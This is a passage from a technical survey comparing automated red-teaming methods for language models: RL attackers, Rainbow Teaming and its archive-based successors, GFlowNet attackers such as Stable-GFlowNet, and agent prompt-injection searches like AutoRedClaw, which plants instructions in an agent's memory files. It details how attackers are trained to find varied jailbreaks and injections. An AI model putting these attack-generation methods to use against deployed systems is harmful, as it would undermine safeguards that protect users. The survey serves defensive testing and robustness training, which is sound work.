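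The system rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals. It keeps the old explanations so that a forgotten strategy doesn't count as new again. It adds only new explanations that the current dictionary explains poorly, so thousands of copies can't dominate the dictionary as they dominate a growing history. Between rebuilds, though, the attacker can repeat a new strategy without penalty. It could also exploit the grader, for example with a working attack whose wording hides a familiar strategy.

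With this reward, the coverage score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, and 0.77 on Llama 3.1 8B, where RL-Hammer had levelled off near 0.35. This evidence is weaker than the gap suggests, because the attacker trained on the same kind of score and nobody has checked the grader against human judgement. ChatInject is also only one family of attacks.

He and colleagues also ran a more practical test. They trained targets on each attacker's successes. Supervised training teaches the target to copy correct actions, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task and ignoring the injected one. They then attacked the targets with three methods not used in training, two of which could make about 250 attempts per task. The table shows the highest success rate among the three methods, so lower is better.

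| Source of training attacks | Training tasks it broke | Highest success after reinforcement learning | Highest success after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: RL-Hammer | 33% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B: PISmith | 69% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B: PIPETTE | 71% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: RL-Hammer | 25% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: PISmith | 27% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: PIPETTE | 41% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

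PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but the target was much easier to break after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks than on RL-Hammer's. An attacker's success rate was therefore a poor predictor of how useful its attacks were for training. Training on *PIPETTE*'s attacks gave the best protection in all four comparisons.

This test comes closer to measuring coverage than any embedding distance does, because a target trained on one trick should still fail against others. The test set had only 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 points, and some of the gaps between RL-Hammer and PISmith are a single task. *PIPETTE* also supplied the most training attacks and sampled them differently from the others, so the results can't show how much of the protection came from the strategy reward.

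### Varied attacks without a reward for variety

GPT-Red, the attacker OpenAI described in July 2026, seems to be a counterexample to much of this. Wallace and colleagues report that it writes novel and varied attacks, but none of the rewards they describe includes a diversity term. For prompt injection, the attacker earns its reward if the attack obeys the scenario's rules and achieves its goal. When the attacker tries to draw out forbidden content, the reward rises with how harmful the answer is.

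Wallace and colleagues attribute the variety of attacks to the targets. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained against a fixed target were also more likely to collapse, which is consistent with Tava's frozen-target run. GPT-Red instead trained against many targets, including some that were highly robust to particular kinds of attack.

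In the ten-mode example, if nine targets each have a different best mode, an attacker that can recognise its target gets the most reward by using nine modes. GPT-Red can recognise its target because it tries drafts on it before submitting an attack. But the reward doesn't encourage it to use more than one mode against any single target, and a developer about to release a model usually wants to know all the ways that model fails.

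The evidence for variety is mostly qualitative. Wallace and colleagues inspected the attacks and found strong diversity even among attempts in the same environment, but they don't report a count of strategies or a diversity score. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the target's own reasoning, appeared only later. In a more systematic test, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen targets and replayed the attacks that worked on one target against the other eight. Many didn't transfer, so the attacker was adapting to its targets. This test measures variety between targets, not how many ways the attacker had found to break any one of them.

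GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and its test results provide some indirect evidence of their coverage. It resisted every attack in a collection that human red-teamers wrote for a 2025 competition, so GPT-Red may have covered most of the weaknesses those people found. But GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in its other training, and the competitors wrote their attacks for older models. In the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. This is weaker evidence of coverage, because an attacker with only one kind of attack would also start to fail once the target was trained to resist it.

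## Experiments with mutation and archives of attacks

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning holds its attacks only in its weights, so training on one kind of attack can make it forget another. Mutation-based search stores the attacks themselves, but the store can fill up with versions of a single attack. Quality-diversity archives prevent this by limiting which attacks compete with each other.

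### How an archive changes the search

A basic mutation search keeps a pool of attacks and repeats four steps.

1. Choose an attack from the pool as the parent.
2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite it.
3. Send the new attack to the target and have the judge score the response.
4. If the new attack scores higher than the weakest attack in the pool, put it in that attack's place. Otherwise, discard it.

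Small changes to a good attack often give another good attack, so its descendants gradually replace everything else in the pool. This happened in Zhang and Wan's search, where the five surviving prompts became almost identical when the search didn't use a DPP to select them.

An archive changes the fourth step by sorting attacks into cells, so that a new attack competes only with the one already in its cell. Suppose a grid has three types of risk (fraud, hate and privacy) and three styles (role play, slang and hypotheticals), and the judge's scores run from 0 to 1. The archive starts with attack A, which uses role play for fraud and scores 0.6, and attack B, which uses slang for hate and scores 0.2. In each round, the search picks a parent and a cell for the new attack.

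| Round | Parent | Cell | New attack | Current attack in the cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Privacy, role play | C, 0.4 | None | Store C |
| 2 | A | Hate, slang | D, 0.3 | B, 0.2 | Replace B with D |
| 3 | C | Fraud, role play | E, 0.5 | A, 0.6 | Discard E |
| 4 | D | Fraud, slang | F, 0.7 | None | Store F |

After four rounds, the grid looks like this.

| | Role play | Slang | Hypotheticals |
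|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A, 0.6 | F, 0.7 | Empty |
| Hate | Empty | D, 0.3 | Empty |
| Privacy | C, 0.4 | Empty | Empty |

The archive keeps D and discards E, even though E scored higher. A basic search that kept the best two attacks would have replaced B with C, rejected D, and then replaced C with E. It would have ended with A and E, both of which use role play for fraud. It also couldn't have produced F, the strongest attack, because F descends from D.

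### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) introduced this kind of archive to red teaming. It adapted MAP-Elites, a 2015 evolutionary algorithm, using a grid of ten risks by ten attack styles. The search picks a parent attack at random and a cell for the new attack, favouring cells whose current attacks work poorly. A mutator rewrites the parent once for that cell's risk and once for its style. A judge then compares the target model's responses to the new attack and the cell's current one, and the archive keeps the attack that drew the more unsafe response. If the judge gave numerical scores instead, an attack with the top score could never lose its place to a better one.

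The method stores each attack in the archive cell that the mutator was instructed to target, without checking that the attack belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this because a classifier can be wrong, and because a mutator without assigned targets may miss whole categories. The drawback is that if the mutator doesn't follow its instructions, the archive can fill with attacks that don't match their labels.

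One attack can also fit many cells. To limit this, Rainbow Teaming discards a new attack if its BLEU overlap with its parent exceeds 0.6, which removed about 24% of rewrites. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its most effective prompts in several cells. A full grid can therefore contain far fewer kinds of attack than it has cells. The filter is a simple form of repulsion, but it compares an attack only with its parent, so near-copies with different parents can both survive.

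After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024. On Llama 2, the search did worse both when it wrote every attack from scratch and when it could only mutate an attack within its own cell, which supports the explanation based on stepping stones like D. In a separate search for trivia questions that the target answers wrongly, the full method filled 97% of the grid, while a version that wrote each question from scratch filled 90%.

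Samvelyan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the attacks. The success rate of 300 other attacks from the same search fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the attacks in the new archive worked. Both searches used the same grid, so the first archive, though nearly full, had probably missed many failures within its own cells.

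### Keeping several attacks per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of attacks. Every round produces 20 rewrites, and the archive keeps each one that the judge rates more than 60% likely to have drawn an unsafe response. A new attack no longer replaces an old one, so two unrelated attacks can share a cell.

The RainbowPlus paper compares RainbowPlus with its own version of Rainbow Teaming over 1,000 rounds. The table averages the results over six sets of starting prompts. Its success rates and diversity scores for RainbowPlus use only the best attack in each cell, so that the two archives are comparable. Diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU, computed on single words.

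| Target | Success, Rainbow Teaming | Success, RainbowPlus | Diversity, Rainbow Teaming | Diversity, RainbowPlus | Attacks kept by RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 86.4% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 8,100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.9% | 85.7% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 7,165 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 91.7% | 0.83 | 0.85 | 6,370 |
| Ministral 8B | 59.1% | 96.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 10,418 |

Part of the gap in success comes from the rules for storing attacks. Rainbow Teaming puts any attack, however weak, in an empty cell, while RainbowPlus stores only attacks that its judge rates as likely successes. The original Rainbow Teaming also writes one candidate per round instead of 20. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their version of Rainbow Teaming may differ from the original, whose code was not public.

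RainbowPlus kept up to 100 times as many attacks, but this is weak evidence of wider coverage. The diversity scores leave out nearly all the extra attacks because calculating Self-BLEU for thousands of them takes too long. Many of them could be rewordings of the same attack.

RainbowPlus also had a higher average success rate than nine other methods on HarmBench. With 400 rounds of ten rewrites, it succeeded on an average of 81.1% of requests across 12 models, compared with 77.2% for the next best method, AutoDAN-Turbo. It was much weaker on GPT-4.1 Nano, at 6.0% compared with 20.5%.

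### Mutating with personas

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to RainbowPlus. A persona is a short description of a person, and the mutator rewrites each attack as that person might. GPT-4o was the target, the mutator and the judge. Each condition had 200 rounds of ten rewrites. Some conditions used one fixed persona. In others, a language model proposed a new persona for each prompt, and the new persona replaced the current one if it suited the prompt at least as well.

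| Mutation | Success rate | Rounds with a success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 44% | 0.61 |
| With a political strategist | 18% | 60% | 0.49 |
| With a historical revisionist | 28% | 78% | 0.51 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 13% | 45% | 0.60 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13% | 40% | 0.54 |
| With generated red-teaming experts | 23% | 47% | 0.62 |
| With generated ordinary users | 15% | 46% | 0.67 |

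The historical revisionist was the most successful persona, but it made the wording of the attacks less varied. The generated experts doubled the success rate without reducing that variety. However, the share of rounds with at least one success hardly changed, so most of the gain came from more successes within a round. All ten rewrites in a round share a parent and a cell, which makes those extra successes weak evidence of new failure modes.

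Deng and colleagues also tried to measure variety in what makes attacks work. They took the embedding of each successful attack, subtracted that of the most similar failed attack, and averaged the distances between the resulting vectors. Generated users scored highest, at 1.11 compared with 0.92 for RainbowPlus alone. The subtraction should remove much of what the two attacks have in common, such as their topic, but the score also counts differences between them that had nothing to do with the success.

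*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and again found higher success rates with similar diversity. The paper argues that a persona is more than another axis for the grid, because the mutator can use it to add a tone, motive and pretext that nobody listed. This could help a search find attacks that the grid's designers didn't foresee. But the archive still files those attacks under the old risks and styles, so counting cells wouldn't reveal them.

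### Training generators for different cells

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined an archive with trained attackers. Their method, QDRT, uses a grid of 14 risks by 11 styles, or 154 cells. Four attackers based on GPT-2 divide the styles among themselves, and every 400 training steps the system reassigns each style, favouring attackers that already produce it often. At each step, an attacker receives a cell to aim for and earns

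reward = P(requested risk) × P(requested style) × toxicity

where judge models supply all three numbers. If an attack has a toxicity of 0.9 and the judges give 0.8 for the risk and 0.5 for the style, it earns 0.36. An equally toxic attack in the attacker's favourite style, to which the judge gives a probability of only 0.05 of being the requested one, earns 0.036. An attacker therefore can't collect the full reward by repeating one style.

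The attackers train with the GFlowNet method of Lee and colleagues and reuse earlier attacks from an archive that keeps many attacks per cell. The table compares this approach with other methods on the same grid. Coverage here is the share of cells that contain any attack, and the QD-score is the sum of the toxicity scores of the best attack in each cell. In the three-by-three example, coverage would be 44% and the QD-score would be 2.0.

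| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: coverage | QD-score | Gemma 2 9B: coverage | QD-score | Qwen2.5 7B: coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 66% | 53.2 | 46% | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 60% | 52.2 | 69% | 51.9 | 73% | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning with a requested cell | 75% | 64.0 | 83% | 66.3 | 82% | 101.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 | 58% | 63.9 | 68% | 81.2 |
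| Fine-tuning, then GFlowNet | 74% | 80.2 | 75% | 77.0 | 80% | 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 | 98% | 93.9 | 98% | 130.2 |

REINFORCE raised the QD-score on all three targets but lowered coverage, which fits the narrowing in Tava's records. Telling the fine-tuned model which cell to fill gave slightly more coverage than GFlowNet training, without reinforcement learning. This supports Bullwinkel and colleagues' suggestion to tell the attacker which strategy to use. The number of attackers mattered less, since two already covered 96% of the grid on Gemma 2.

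All the trained attackers had the same number of steps and evaluations. QDRT took about 48 hours, compared with 112 for REINFORCE or the GFlowNet, because its attackers can train in parallel.

This measure of coverage is generous because a cell counts even if its attack fails. QDRT's advantage comes mainly from filling more cells. On Llama 3.1, its attacks averaged a toxicity of about 0.69 per filled cell, almost the same as the GFlowNet's 0.70. Wang and colleagues also trained QDRT on the same grid they used to score it. To check that it hadn't just overfit to one judge, they had another model relabel the styles. QDRT's scores fell by 2–10%, but it stayed well ahead. They haven't yet tested whether the ranking holds with a different list of styles.

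These results also suggest that the RainbowPlus study underestimated its baseline, Rainbow Teaming. In that study, only 5.9% of Rainbow Teaming's attacks on Gemma 2 9B succeeded. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the same model, its attacks had an average toxicity of about 0.52 per filled cell. The two studies used different measures, but the gap between their results is large enough to make an underestimate plausible.

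### How coverage grows with more attacks on agents

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a grid of nine risks and 12 strategies, or 108 pairs, to agents such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant that stores instructions, memories and reusable skills in files between sessions. "Inject" attacks are attempts to plant malicious instructions in the agent's files through something it reads, such as a web page. "Trigger" attacks start with the instructions already in the files and test whether the agent acts on them. A program then checks the files and application records to determine whether the attack succeeded, which is more reliable than asking a language model.

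AutoRedClaw gives the model that writes the attacks two summaries of those collected so far. The first counts the attacks for each combination of categories, and the model has to favour combinations with few attacks. The second describes settings, phrasings and pretexts that keep recurring, which the model has to avoid. The counts work like an archive, and the description works as a form of repulsion expressed in text.

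In the study's description, the first 500 successful attacks included every risk and every strategy, more than 95 of the 108 pairs for trigger attacks, and more than 65 for inject attacks. Each success cost 10 cents or less to generate. To judge how good this coverage is, we can compare it with chance. If n successes fall at random among 108 equally likely pairs, the average number of pairs they reach is

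108 × (1 − (107/108)ⁿ)

For 500 successes, this is 107 pairs, more than the thresholds given for either kind of attack. But the plot of these results counts generated attacks instead of successful ones. Li and colleagues report success rates of 46.1% for trigger and 20.1% for inject at 1,500 generated attacks. At those rates, 500 attacks would include about 230 successes for trigger and 100 for inject. Chance would then give about 95 and 66 pairs, almost exactly what they found.

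If the plot's label is correct, the steering spread the successes about as evenly as assigning the model random pairs would have. That is still useful if an unguided model keeps returning to a few familiar pairs, as Li and colleagues say it does. A run with random pairs would show whether the summaries add anything. Coverage may be lower for inject attacks because an agent resists some of the pairs, rather than because the model neglected them.

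The categories help developers decide what to fix first. Against NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw built for security, 48.7% of inject attacks succeeded overall, but 83.3% of those aimed at destructive actions did. An average success rate or an embedding distance would not show this weakness.

### Archives and repulsion compared

In one respect, an archive is equivalent to a DPP whose kernel treats attacks in the same cell as copies and attacks in different cells as unrelated. The most probable set with one attack for each filled cell contains the best attack from each, which is what a standard archive stores. In the three-by-three example, that set is A, C, D and F.

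An archive and an embedding-based kernel get their similarities from different sources. People choose the archive's cells, so coverage is easy to count and read, but it can't show failures outside the grid. QDRT's style judge, for example, has to assign every attack to one of 11 styles. It would put a new style under an old label, where a more toxic attack of a familiar kind could replace it. A kernel based on embeddings needs no list of categories, so it can reward a kind of attack that nobody thought to name, but it can't detect differences that the embedding doesn't capture.

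Wang and colleagues came close to comparing the two mechanisms directly. Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet reuses earlier attacks from a store that rejects any attack too close to an existing one in wording or embedding. Wang and colleagues argue that distant prompts aren't necessarily different attacks, and that the distance threshold is hard to set. When they replaced the store with an archive in a version of QDRT without requested cells, both coverage and the QD-score rose on three small models. This favours the archive, but both measures are calculated from the archive's own cells, and a test based on embedding distance might have favoured the store.

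The two mechanisms could work well together within a cell. RainbowPlus kept about 100 attacks per cell on average on Ministral 8B, and a DPP could choose five varied ones from each cell. Attacks in the same cell share a type of risk and a style, so differences in topic should distort the kernel less than they do across a whole collection.

The search could keep one trick from filling the grid by rejecting new attacks that are too similar to any stored attack, whereas Rainbow Teaming compares a new attack only with its parent. The comparison could use embeddings with the request removed. The similarity threshold would need care, because a strict one could hide a weakness that affects every type of risk.

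A search could also add cells to its archive as it runs. *PIPETTE*'s dictionary already identifies successful attacks that known strategies explain poorly. The search could group those attacks, give each group a new column in the grid, and try each new strategy on every type of risk.

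## Head-to-head comparisons with samplers that follow the reward distribution

Archives need a grid of categories to tell attacks apart, and DPPs need a kernel. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) needs neither, because it is trained only to sample each attack with probability proportional to its reward. Researchers have compared GFlowNet attackers directly with PPO, archives and other methods, and some of these comparisons measure coverage better than a diversity score can.

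### How the loss spreads the attacks

Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker writes the text x, and R(x) the reward for that text. The goal is p(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts. Nobody can add up that sum, so training treats Z as one more number to learn. The usual objective, called trajectory balance, gives each text the loss

loss(x) = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

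The trajectory is the sequence of tokens that builds the text. The loss is zero for every text only if p is proportional to R.

Suppose only three texts are possible and their rewards add up to 2. The error in the table is the quantity inside the brackets, computed with the correct Z.

| Text | Reward | Current probability | Desired probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
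| B | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 | −1.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

A positive error means that the attacker writes the text too often. Training therefore makes A less likely and B more likely, although both work equally well. Training on expected reward would instead widen the gap between them, because A and B would have the same advantage of 0.07 and A is already more probable.

This produces variety without repulsion, since the loss is computed on each text separately, without measuring its similarity to others. But the sampler spreads attacks over texts instead of failure modes. If one failure mode has 1,000 possible wordings and another has ten, all with the same reward, a perfect GFlowNet puts 99% of its attacks in the larger mode. A k-DPP with an ideal kernel would never select two attacks from the same mode.

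The desired distribution is also less new than it looks. Lee and colleagues, who brought GFlowNets to red teaming in 2024, multiply two factors to get the reward:

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · q(x)^(1/γ)

Here s(x) is the judge's score, averaged over several responses, and q(x) is the probability of the text under the starting model. With γ at 1, this is the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β would reach if its reward were log s(x), so it is just as sensitive to β. If the starting model gives two attacks equal probability, this distribution makes one that scores 0.9 about 3.2 times as probable as one that scores 0.8 when β is 0.1, and about 130,000 times as probable when β is 0.01.

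A GFlowNet can train on old attacks from a store or unusual ones sampled at a high temperature, whereas ordinary policy-gradient methods learn only from what the attacker writes now. This is possible because the GFlowNet's loss should be zero for every text, whoever wrote it. But it still has to come across an attack to learn from it. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* that training corrects the probabilities only of the sequences it visits. They propose an extra push towards sequences that the model visits but still writes too rarely. This sped up learning on standard GFlowNet benchmarks, but they didn't try it on attackers.

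### The first GFlowNet attacker

Lee and colleagues found that GFlowNet training alone worked poorly on targets with safety training, where few prompts earn a high reward. They added a second stage that collects every prompt from the first stage that passes thresholds for toxicity and natural language, then trains a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. The table shows the success rates of attackers trained against Gemma 2B, a 2024 model, when attacking that model and ten others from 2023 and 2024.

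| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Ten other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown five example attacks | 18.3% | 8–27% |
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 23–77% |

REINFORCE's success was all or nothing because it had collapsed to nearly identical prompts. Most of the GFlowNet's success comes from the second stage, which weights all the collected prompts equally, so the finished attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward. The GFlowNet was still important because it found those prompts. When the researchers instead used PPO with a novelty reward for the first stage against Llama 2 7B, it found none for the second stage to imitate.

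However, that baseline may have been unusually weak. The same kind of attacker succeeded 37% of the time in a 2026 comparison, though against a different target.

In a small later project, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement on newer models. They used the two-stage method to attack Gemma 3 4B. The success rate was 79%, up from 8% for an attacker that had only imitated known attacks, and the average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. They acknowledge that the attacks are still quite similar, and they did not test any rival method.

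### Why VERA can still favour a few modes

*VERA*, the variational attacker from June 2025, has almost the same objective. It minimises KL(q ‖ p), where q is the attacker's distribution over prompts and p is proportional to the starting model's probability for a prompt times the judge's score. This divergence averages over prompts the attacker generates, and its entropy term penalises putting too much probability on any one prompt. *VERA-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, describes this term as preventing mode collapse.

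That is true at the exact optimum, where q matches p everywhere. But real attackers fall short of the optimum, and KL(q ‖ p) penalizes missing modes only lightly. Suppose p is split equally among ten modes. An attacker that stays in one of them has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3. Another attacker covers all ten equally, but a fifth of its attempts are text to which p gives a total probability of one in a billion, such as gibberish. Its divergence is 3.6, so the attacker that misses nine modes scores better on this objective. KL(p ‖ q), by contrast, would be infinite for the narrow attacker.

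Training makes this worse because modes the attacker never samples don't affect the update. Dall'Antonia and colleagues show that a GFlowNet has the same weakness if it learns only from its own current outputs, since its average update then points in the same direction as the gradient of this KL divergence. Any advantage a GFlowNet has over VERA should therefore come mostly from training on stored and exploratory attacks.

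The experiments with VERA don't settle how varied its attacks are. VERA trains a separate attacker for each harmful request and stops at the first success, because the attacker tended to degenerate with further training. Much of the variety may therefore come from the starting model. *VERA* measures diversity only by how much wording the attacks share, and by that measure VERA's attacks were more varied than those of two methods that start from hand-written templates. It also reports that a KL weight of 0.8 gave a 94% success rate, compared with 76.5% without the penalty, but it doesn't report how either setting affected variety. On HarmBench, VERA's average success rate over eight models, mostly from 2023, was 50.5%, about ten points above the next best method, but the baselines didn't include a GFlowNet.

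### Removing the easy failures

GFlowNet attackers can also settle on a few kinds of attack. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such attacker mostly asked for private information in slightly different ways. The average embedding distance between its prompts was fairly high, but most of them fell into a few categories of harm.

They address this by changing the target during the search. At regular intervals, they train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, reset the attacker to its starting weights, empty its store and restart the search. Attacks of the old kind no longer earn a reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. Variety stopped growing after about five rounds. The extra training added about 6% to the running time, and the number of reward queries was the same as for the other trained attackers.

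This method is effectively a form of repulsion, because it lowers the value of attacks that resemble earlier ones. Two attacks count as similar if the same fix stops both, which is close to the definition of novelty that Li and colleagues proposed. The method therefore doesn't need an embedding that captures the cause of a failure, but it does depend on how far the fix generalises. If the target learns to refuse only certain wordings, the attacker can exploit the same weakness with new ones.

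In Tava's experiments, the attacker still narrowed when the target was trained alongside it. The reset in Yun and colleagues' method may explain the difference. Their final set of attacks combines all the rounds, so each attacker can be narrow as long as the attackers focus on different attacks.

Yun and colleagues trained copies of four small target models on 1,024 attacks from each method, then tested them against attacks from the various methods. Targets trained on REINFORCE attacks resisted 81% of attacks on average, compared with 83% for PPO with a novelty reward, 91% for the ordinary GFlowNet and 99.7% for the GFlowNet with a changing target. Attacks from the changing-target GFlowNet succeeded 31% of the time against the target trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target trained on changing-target attacks.

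Nine larger models were also trained on attacks collected against one small model. After training on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, they resisted 77% of attacks on average, compared with 75% after training on prompts from an untrained attacker, so the GFlowNet's advantage on the original target mostly disappeared on other models. After training on attacks collected with the changing target, they resisted 99% on average.

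### What Stable-GFlowNet changes

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the narrowing to errors in estimating Z. An estimate that is too high makes every text look overproduced. In the three-text example, estimating Z at 4 instead of 2 gives C an error of 0.69, so training would make C rarer even though its probability is already right.

Their method, published in May 2026, compares two attacks at a time:

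loss(x, y) = [ log(p(x) / p(y)) − log(R(x) / R(y)) ]²

Z cancels out in the pairwise loss. A and B have equal rewards, but A is eight times as probable, so the pair has a loss of (log 8)², or 4.3. Kwon and colleagues prove that this loss has the same optimum as trajectory balance. It compares every pair in a batch, which adds almost no time because the language model still processes each attack only once. The loss uses the attacks' probabilities and rewards but not their similarity, so it is not a form of repulsion.

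Two other changes deal with unreliable rewards. The method ignores a pair of attacks if the logarithms of their rewards differ by less than a threshold, typically 0.5, because such a gap may be noise. At that threshold, it never directly compares two attacks that both score above 0.61, so they reach the right balance only through comparisons with weaker attacks. The method also gives no reward to a text whose seven least predictable tokens are too improbable on average. This fluency filter replaces the starting model's probability in the reward, so an attack no longer loses reward just because the starting model would rarely write it.

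Kwon and colleagues added these changes one by one.

| Version | Unique attacks |
|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, reward multiplied by the starting model's probability | 14 |
| Trajectory balance with the fluency filter | 67 |
| Pairwise loss with the fluency filter | 108 |
| The same, ignoring pairs with similar rewards | 121 |

The largest gain came from the filter, which changes the attacker's target distribution, not from the new loss. Subtracting the batch's average or median error instead of learning Z gave 106 and 110, about the same as the pairwise loss. This fits GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that a policy tied to its starting model keeps that model's preferences. Without either the filter or the starting model's probability, the attacker found nothing under both losses because it learned to write gibberish that the judge scored as mildly toxic.

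Stable-GFlowNet also uses some repulsion. Like Lee and colleagues' attacker, it reuses old attacks from a store that admits only prompts unlike those already there. Stable-GFlowNet requires a cosine similarity below 0.4, and it draws a third of each training batch from this store.

### The count of unique attacks

In the main comparison, the attacker and the target were both 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and Llama Guard 3 was the judge. Each method produced 1,024 attacks. An attack counted as successful if its average score over five responses exceeded 0.5. To count unique attacks, Kwon and colleagues clustered the successful ones at a similarity threshold of 0.7. The figures are averages of three trials, and the numbers of successes were calculated from the success rates.

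| Attacker | Success rate | Successes | Unique attacks | Unique per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 939 | 3 | 0.3 |
| PPO with curiosity | 36.8% | 376 | 4 | 1 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 960 | 18 | 2 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 677 | 33 | 5 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 948 | 134 | 14 |

PPO and the two GFlowNets all succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the number of unique attacks they found ranged from 3 to 134. A developer who looked only at success rates would miss this difference.

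The best method depends on whether attempts or successes are limited. Stable-GFlowNet found the most unique attacks in 1,024 attempts, but nearly every success of Jailbreak-R1, an eight-billion-parameter attacker trained with GRPO, formed its own cluster. If we took 75 successes from each method, Stable-GFlowNet could at best match Jailbreak-R1's number of unique attacks. Jailbreak-R1 would need about 1,800 attempts to reach 134 unique attacks if its successes stayed distinct, which becomes less likely as they accumulate.

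The budget of 1,024 also excludes training. Stable-GFlowNet generates 64 new attacks per update, so the 400 updates for which the paper gives timings would test about 25,600 attacks on the target before the evaluation. Kwon and colleagues used Jailbreak-R1 as released, without training it on this target. If it had made as many total attempts as Stable-GFlowNet and its success rate had stayed the same, it would have had about 1,960 successes. However, its developers had already trained it against eight other models, and it is five times the size of the other attackers. Kwon and colleagues treat it as a reference point, not a direct competitor.

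The figure for Rainbow Teaming is probably wrong. Elsewhere the paper lists 38 successes out of 1,024, or 3.7%, and describes the method's success rate as low. If 38 is right, Rainbow Teaming's archive produced varied attacks that seldom worked. Its 33 clusters would amount to 87 per 100 successes, much closer to the ratio for Jailbreak-R1 than to those for the GFlowNets.

Other measures of diversity also change the ranking. Stable-GFlowNet's average embedding distance was 0.48, compared with 0.80 for Jailbreak-R1 and 0.79 for Rainbow Teaming. Its attacks covered seven categories of harm, the same number as Jailbreak-R1's. HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups, produced 81 clusters for Stable-GFlowNet and only 8 for Jailbreak-R1, but it leaves out attacks that resemble no others, which may be the ones a developer most wants to see.

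The number of unique attacks also depends on the similarity threshold of 0.7. Raising it splits clusters, until every distinct successful text counts as unique and the count reflects little besides success. Jailbreak-R1's count can't exceed 75 at any threshold, while Stable-GFlowNet's could reach several hundred. In Kwon and colleagues' plot, the GFlowNets' counts climb with the threshold while those of most other methods level off. Even at 0.7, one strategy applied to 134 requests could count as 134 unique attacks, because in Song and colleagues' test, which used a different embedding model, the average similarity between prompts that shared only a strategy was far below 0.7.

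### Attacking targets trained on another method's attacks

In the cross-attack test, Kwon and colleagues trained copies of the target to refuse one method's attacks, then attacked them with each of the other methods. If the first method had covered all the failure modes that a second one uses, the second should fail. The test requires no clustering, and a method would gain little from a thousand rewordings of one trick, even if their embeddings were far apart.

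The table shows success rates. Each column after the first is a copy of the target trained on the attacks of the method named.

| Attacker | Original target | GFlowNet | Jailbreak-R1 | Rainbow Teaming | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

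Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time against the target trained on the GFlowNet's attacks, and the successful ones fell into 43 distinct clusters. The GFlowNet's attacks almost never worked against the target trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. Stable-GFlowNet had therefore found nearly all the attacks the GFlowNet had, along with many others. PPO succeeded 92% of the time on the original target but at most 0.03% of the time on any of the trained copies, as expected given that it had only three unique attacks.

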